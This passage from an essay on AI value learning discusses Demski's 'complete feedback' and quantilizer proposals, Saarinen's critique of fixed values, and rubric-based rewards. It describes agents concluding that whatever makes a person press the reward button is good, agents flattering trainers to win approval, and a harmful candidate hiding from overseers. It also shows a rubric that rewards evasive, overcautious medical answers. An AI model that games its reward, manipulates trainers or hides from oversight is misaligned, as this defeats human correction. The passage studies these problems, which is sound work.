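This places several demands on feedback. It must be allowed to be uncertain, so that a remark can make a conclusion more likely without settling it. The agent must also be able to reinterpret old feedback in light of what it learns later. Suppose a customer rates three similar cakes at 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, giving the baker an average of 6. The baker then discovers that the customer misread the third form and thought 1 was the best score. The 2 should have been a 9, which raises the average to 8.33.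 The baker can make this correction only because she kept all three ratings, which a temporal-difference learner that stored only its current estimate would not have.

Feedback should also be possible at every level. A woman can tell an agent that her lunch was good. She can also tell it that she is polite, so "quite nice" from her means she didn't like the food, and that it is too quick to generalise from one person's manners to another's. Each later remark is about how to interpret the one before it. If a designer built a separate part of the system for each level, no feedback could correct the highest part. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) raises a regress of goals with the same form for AI systems that have to learn their final values. Demski aims for a single system in which people can correct any standard, including the ones the system uses to handle corrections.

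Some mistakes show up only in how an agent reasons. An agent that predicts its rewards well may work out that they come from a person pressing a button, and conclude that whatever makes her press it is good. Further rewards can't count against this hypothesis, because it predicts them correctly, but the person can object to the agent's reasoning.

A Bayesian agent that responds by deleting the hypothesis doesn't learn much from the correction. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that button presses are good, 0.3 to the hypothesis that a signal in the wire from the button is good, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that tidy rooms are good. Deleting the first raises the other two to 0.5 each. The wire hypothesis makes the same kind of mistake as the deleted one, but the correction has made it more likely. The agent needs to learn which kinds of hypothesis are bad, and whatever part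 of it makes that judgement must be open to correction too.

Demski's first attempt at such a system uses quantilizers. It starts with a mixture of candidates. Each candidate contains an action, a way of ranking candidates, a set of candidates it treats as safe, and a cut-off. The system draws three candidates at random, takes the ranking from the first, the safe set from the second and the cut-off from the third, and picks a new candidate at random from the best-ranked part of the safe set. It repeats this until another round would leave the mixture unchanged. Value iteration also stops at such a point, but it has only one when γ is below 1. This system can have many, including some very bad ones, and the starting mixture determines which one it reaches. People can therefore give feedback at any level by changing the probability the system assigns to different starting mixtures being good.

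Demski lists two serious faults in this attempt. The system translates each piece of feedback into a permanent change in its beliefs, so it can't reinterpret the feedback later. A harmful candidate in the starting mixture could also choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle errors, and then disappear from later rounds. People who saw only the final mixture wouldn't see the harmful candidate, so they couldn't object to it.

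In a 2024 essay in the series, Demski describes a simpler requirement, which he calls complete feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people can affect an agent only through its rewards and what it observes. With complete feedback, they can give their opinion on any proposition the agent considers, including those it uses only to explain other things. His example is logical induction, in which an agent's beliefs are the prices in a market where simple programs bet on propositions. A trainer can add a program that bets as she likes, and can cancel another program's influence by taking the opposite side of all its bets.

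The agent accepts the feedback it has already received, but need not trust all the feedback it expects. If it predicts that flattering the trainer would win her approval, it should not treat that approval as a reason to flatter her. Demski calls feedback legitimate when the agent has not obtained it through this kind of manipulation. The trainer has to teach the agent this distinction, and Demski doesn't yet know how to make this safe. An agent that ignores the distinction has a motive to manipulate people. But an agent that applies it may rewrite itself to reject any future feedback it considers illegitimate, which would be disastrous if it had misunderstood what legitimate means.

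Everitt and colleagues proved that errors in feedback can sometimes be found if the number of corrupt sources is strictly limited. Nobody has proved anything comparable for complete feedback. Demski hopes to adapt the existing guarantees for logical induction, and he agreed with a reader who wanted the mathematics spelled out. He presents complete feedback as necessary for safety but not sufficient. A trainer who can correct any belief can also make it worse, and people often overlook problems in an abstract rule that they would easily notice in a particular case.

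### If there are no fixed values to learn

The model of corrupted rewards assumes that a true reward exists, even if the agent never sees it. Saarinen's *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) rejects the corresponding assumption about human values. For example, people may think it acceptable to leave a party early, but not their sister's bachelorette party. Saarinen argues that any such rule will have exceptions, so there is no single set of values for an AI system to learn.

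This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since the exceptions might only mean that the correct rule is complicated. The same utility function can give different values to leaving a sister's party and leaving a colleague's. It is still worth asking how an agent should decide if there is no such function, and Saarinen compares three answers.

The first comes from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who start from the difficulty of comparing one person's happiness with another's. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Each estimates how much it matters to Alice compared with how much it matters to Bob. Suppose Alice puts this ratio at 2 and Bob at 0.5. They take turns moving towards each other's figure until they agree, then use the agreed ratio to decide who gets the cookie. If Bob concedes more and they meet at 1.25, Alice gets it. If Alice concedes more and they meet at 0.8, Bob gets it. Either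 result is a convention that could have been different. Saarinen points out that two people could use the same process to agree to rob a bank.

The second answer, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, concerns people whose values change over time. They should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. In Saarinen's example, someone is deciding how much of her income to save for retirement:

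| | Future self | Present self | Past self | Equal weights | Weights of 50, 25 and 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15 per cent | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10 per cent | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 | 6 |

She should save 10 per cent if the weights are equal, but 15 per cent if her future self counts for half. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past selves who made sacrifices for a goal, and to future selves who share more of one's present beliefs and hopes. These suggestions are also evaluative judgements, and the averaging cannot correct them. Saarinen notes that if a person will later hold authoritarian values, the method gives those values weight now.

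Saarinen prefers the third answer, Demski's system of quantilizers, because it remains open to change and also aims to improve its values. Saarinen says each round of selection is better than the last because the candidates doing the judging have passed earlier rounds, but this follows only if they judge well. If all the early candidates share a blind spot with the people who set up the system, later rounds may preserve it. Saarinen planned a small experiment to compare the three methods, and its results would be better evidence than descriptions of the methods.

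*Learning values, or defining them?* draws a stronger conclusion from the lack of a satisfactory definition of true values. It recommends that designers ask whether a learning procedure is a good definition of those values, instead of whether it will converge on them. This gives designers a question about something they can inspect. However, if a procedure defines a person's values, its results are correct by definition, so designers still need judgements from outside the procedure to call it a bad definition.

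### Written principles as rewards

Developers of language models already use general principles as a source of reward. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices supply the reward for further training. More recently, developers have used rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria, each worth a number of points.

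Most reinforcement learning keeps little of what an evaluator could say. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes the shavings and ganache on a cake but wants far more cherries. If she records only 4 out of 5, the baker can't tell that she wants more cherries. A rubric could score the shavings, ganache and cherries separately. A training method that adds up the points still gives the model a single number, but the separate scores can help people find what is wrong with the rubric.

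Suppose a developer wants answers to medical questions to be honest about uncertainty, and turns this principle into a 10-point rubric. Of two answers to a question on which the evidence is strong, the first is correct, confident and brief. The second lists doubts and exceptions but never answers the question.

| Criterion | Points available | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question correctly | 4 | 4 | 0 |
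| Expresses uncertainty | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions exceptions | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A doctor who reads both answers thinks the first is clearly better. The totals show only that the rubric's ranking differs from hers. The separate scores show that the second criterion rewards doubt even when there is little reason for it. The developer changes it to "is as confident as the evidence justifies", which gives the first answer 3 points and the second answer none. The totals become 7 and 3, and the ranking matches the doctor's.

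This is a small case of reflective equilibrium, in which a judgement about two answers has changed a rule. The rule could also have changed the judgement. If the exceptions had included a dangerous drug interaction, the doctor might have decided that the first answer was worse than she had thought.

Finding the fault early matters because training would spread it. Under the first version of the rubric, the model earns two more points for the evasive answer, so it would learn to give evasive answers to many questions the doctor never sees. A second language model could check far more answers than she can, but if it was trained on the same text as the first, it may have the same tendency toward caution and fail to detect the fault in the rubric. Developers would learn more by asking patients what they did after reading each answer, since some may have missed a treatment they needed because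 the answer didn't recommend it.
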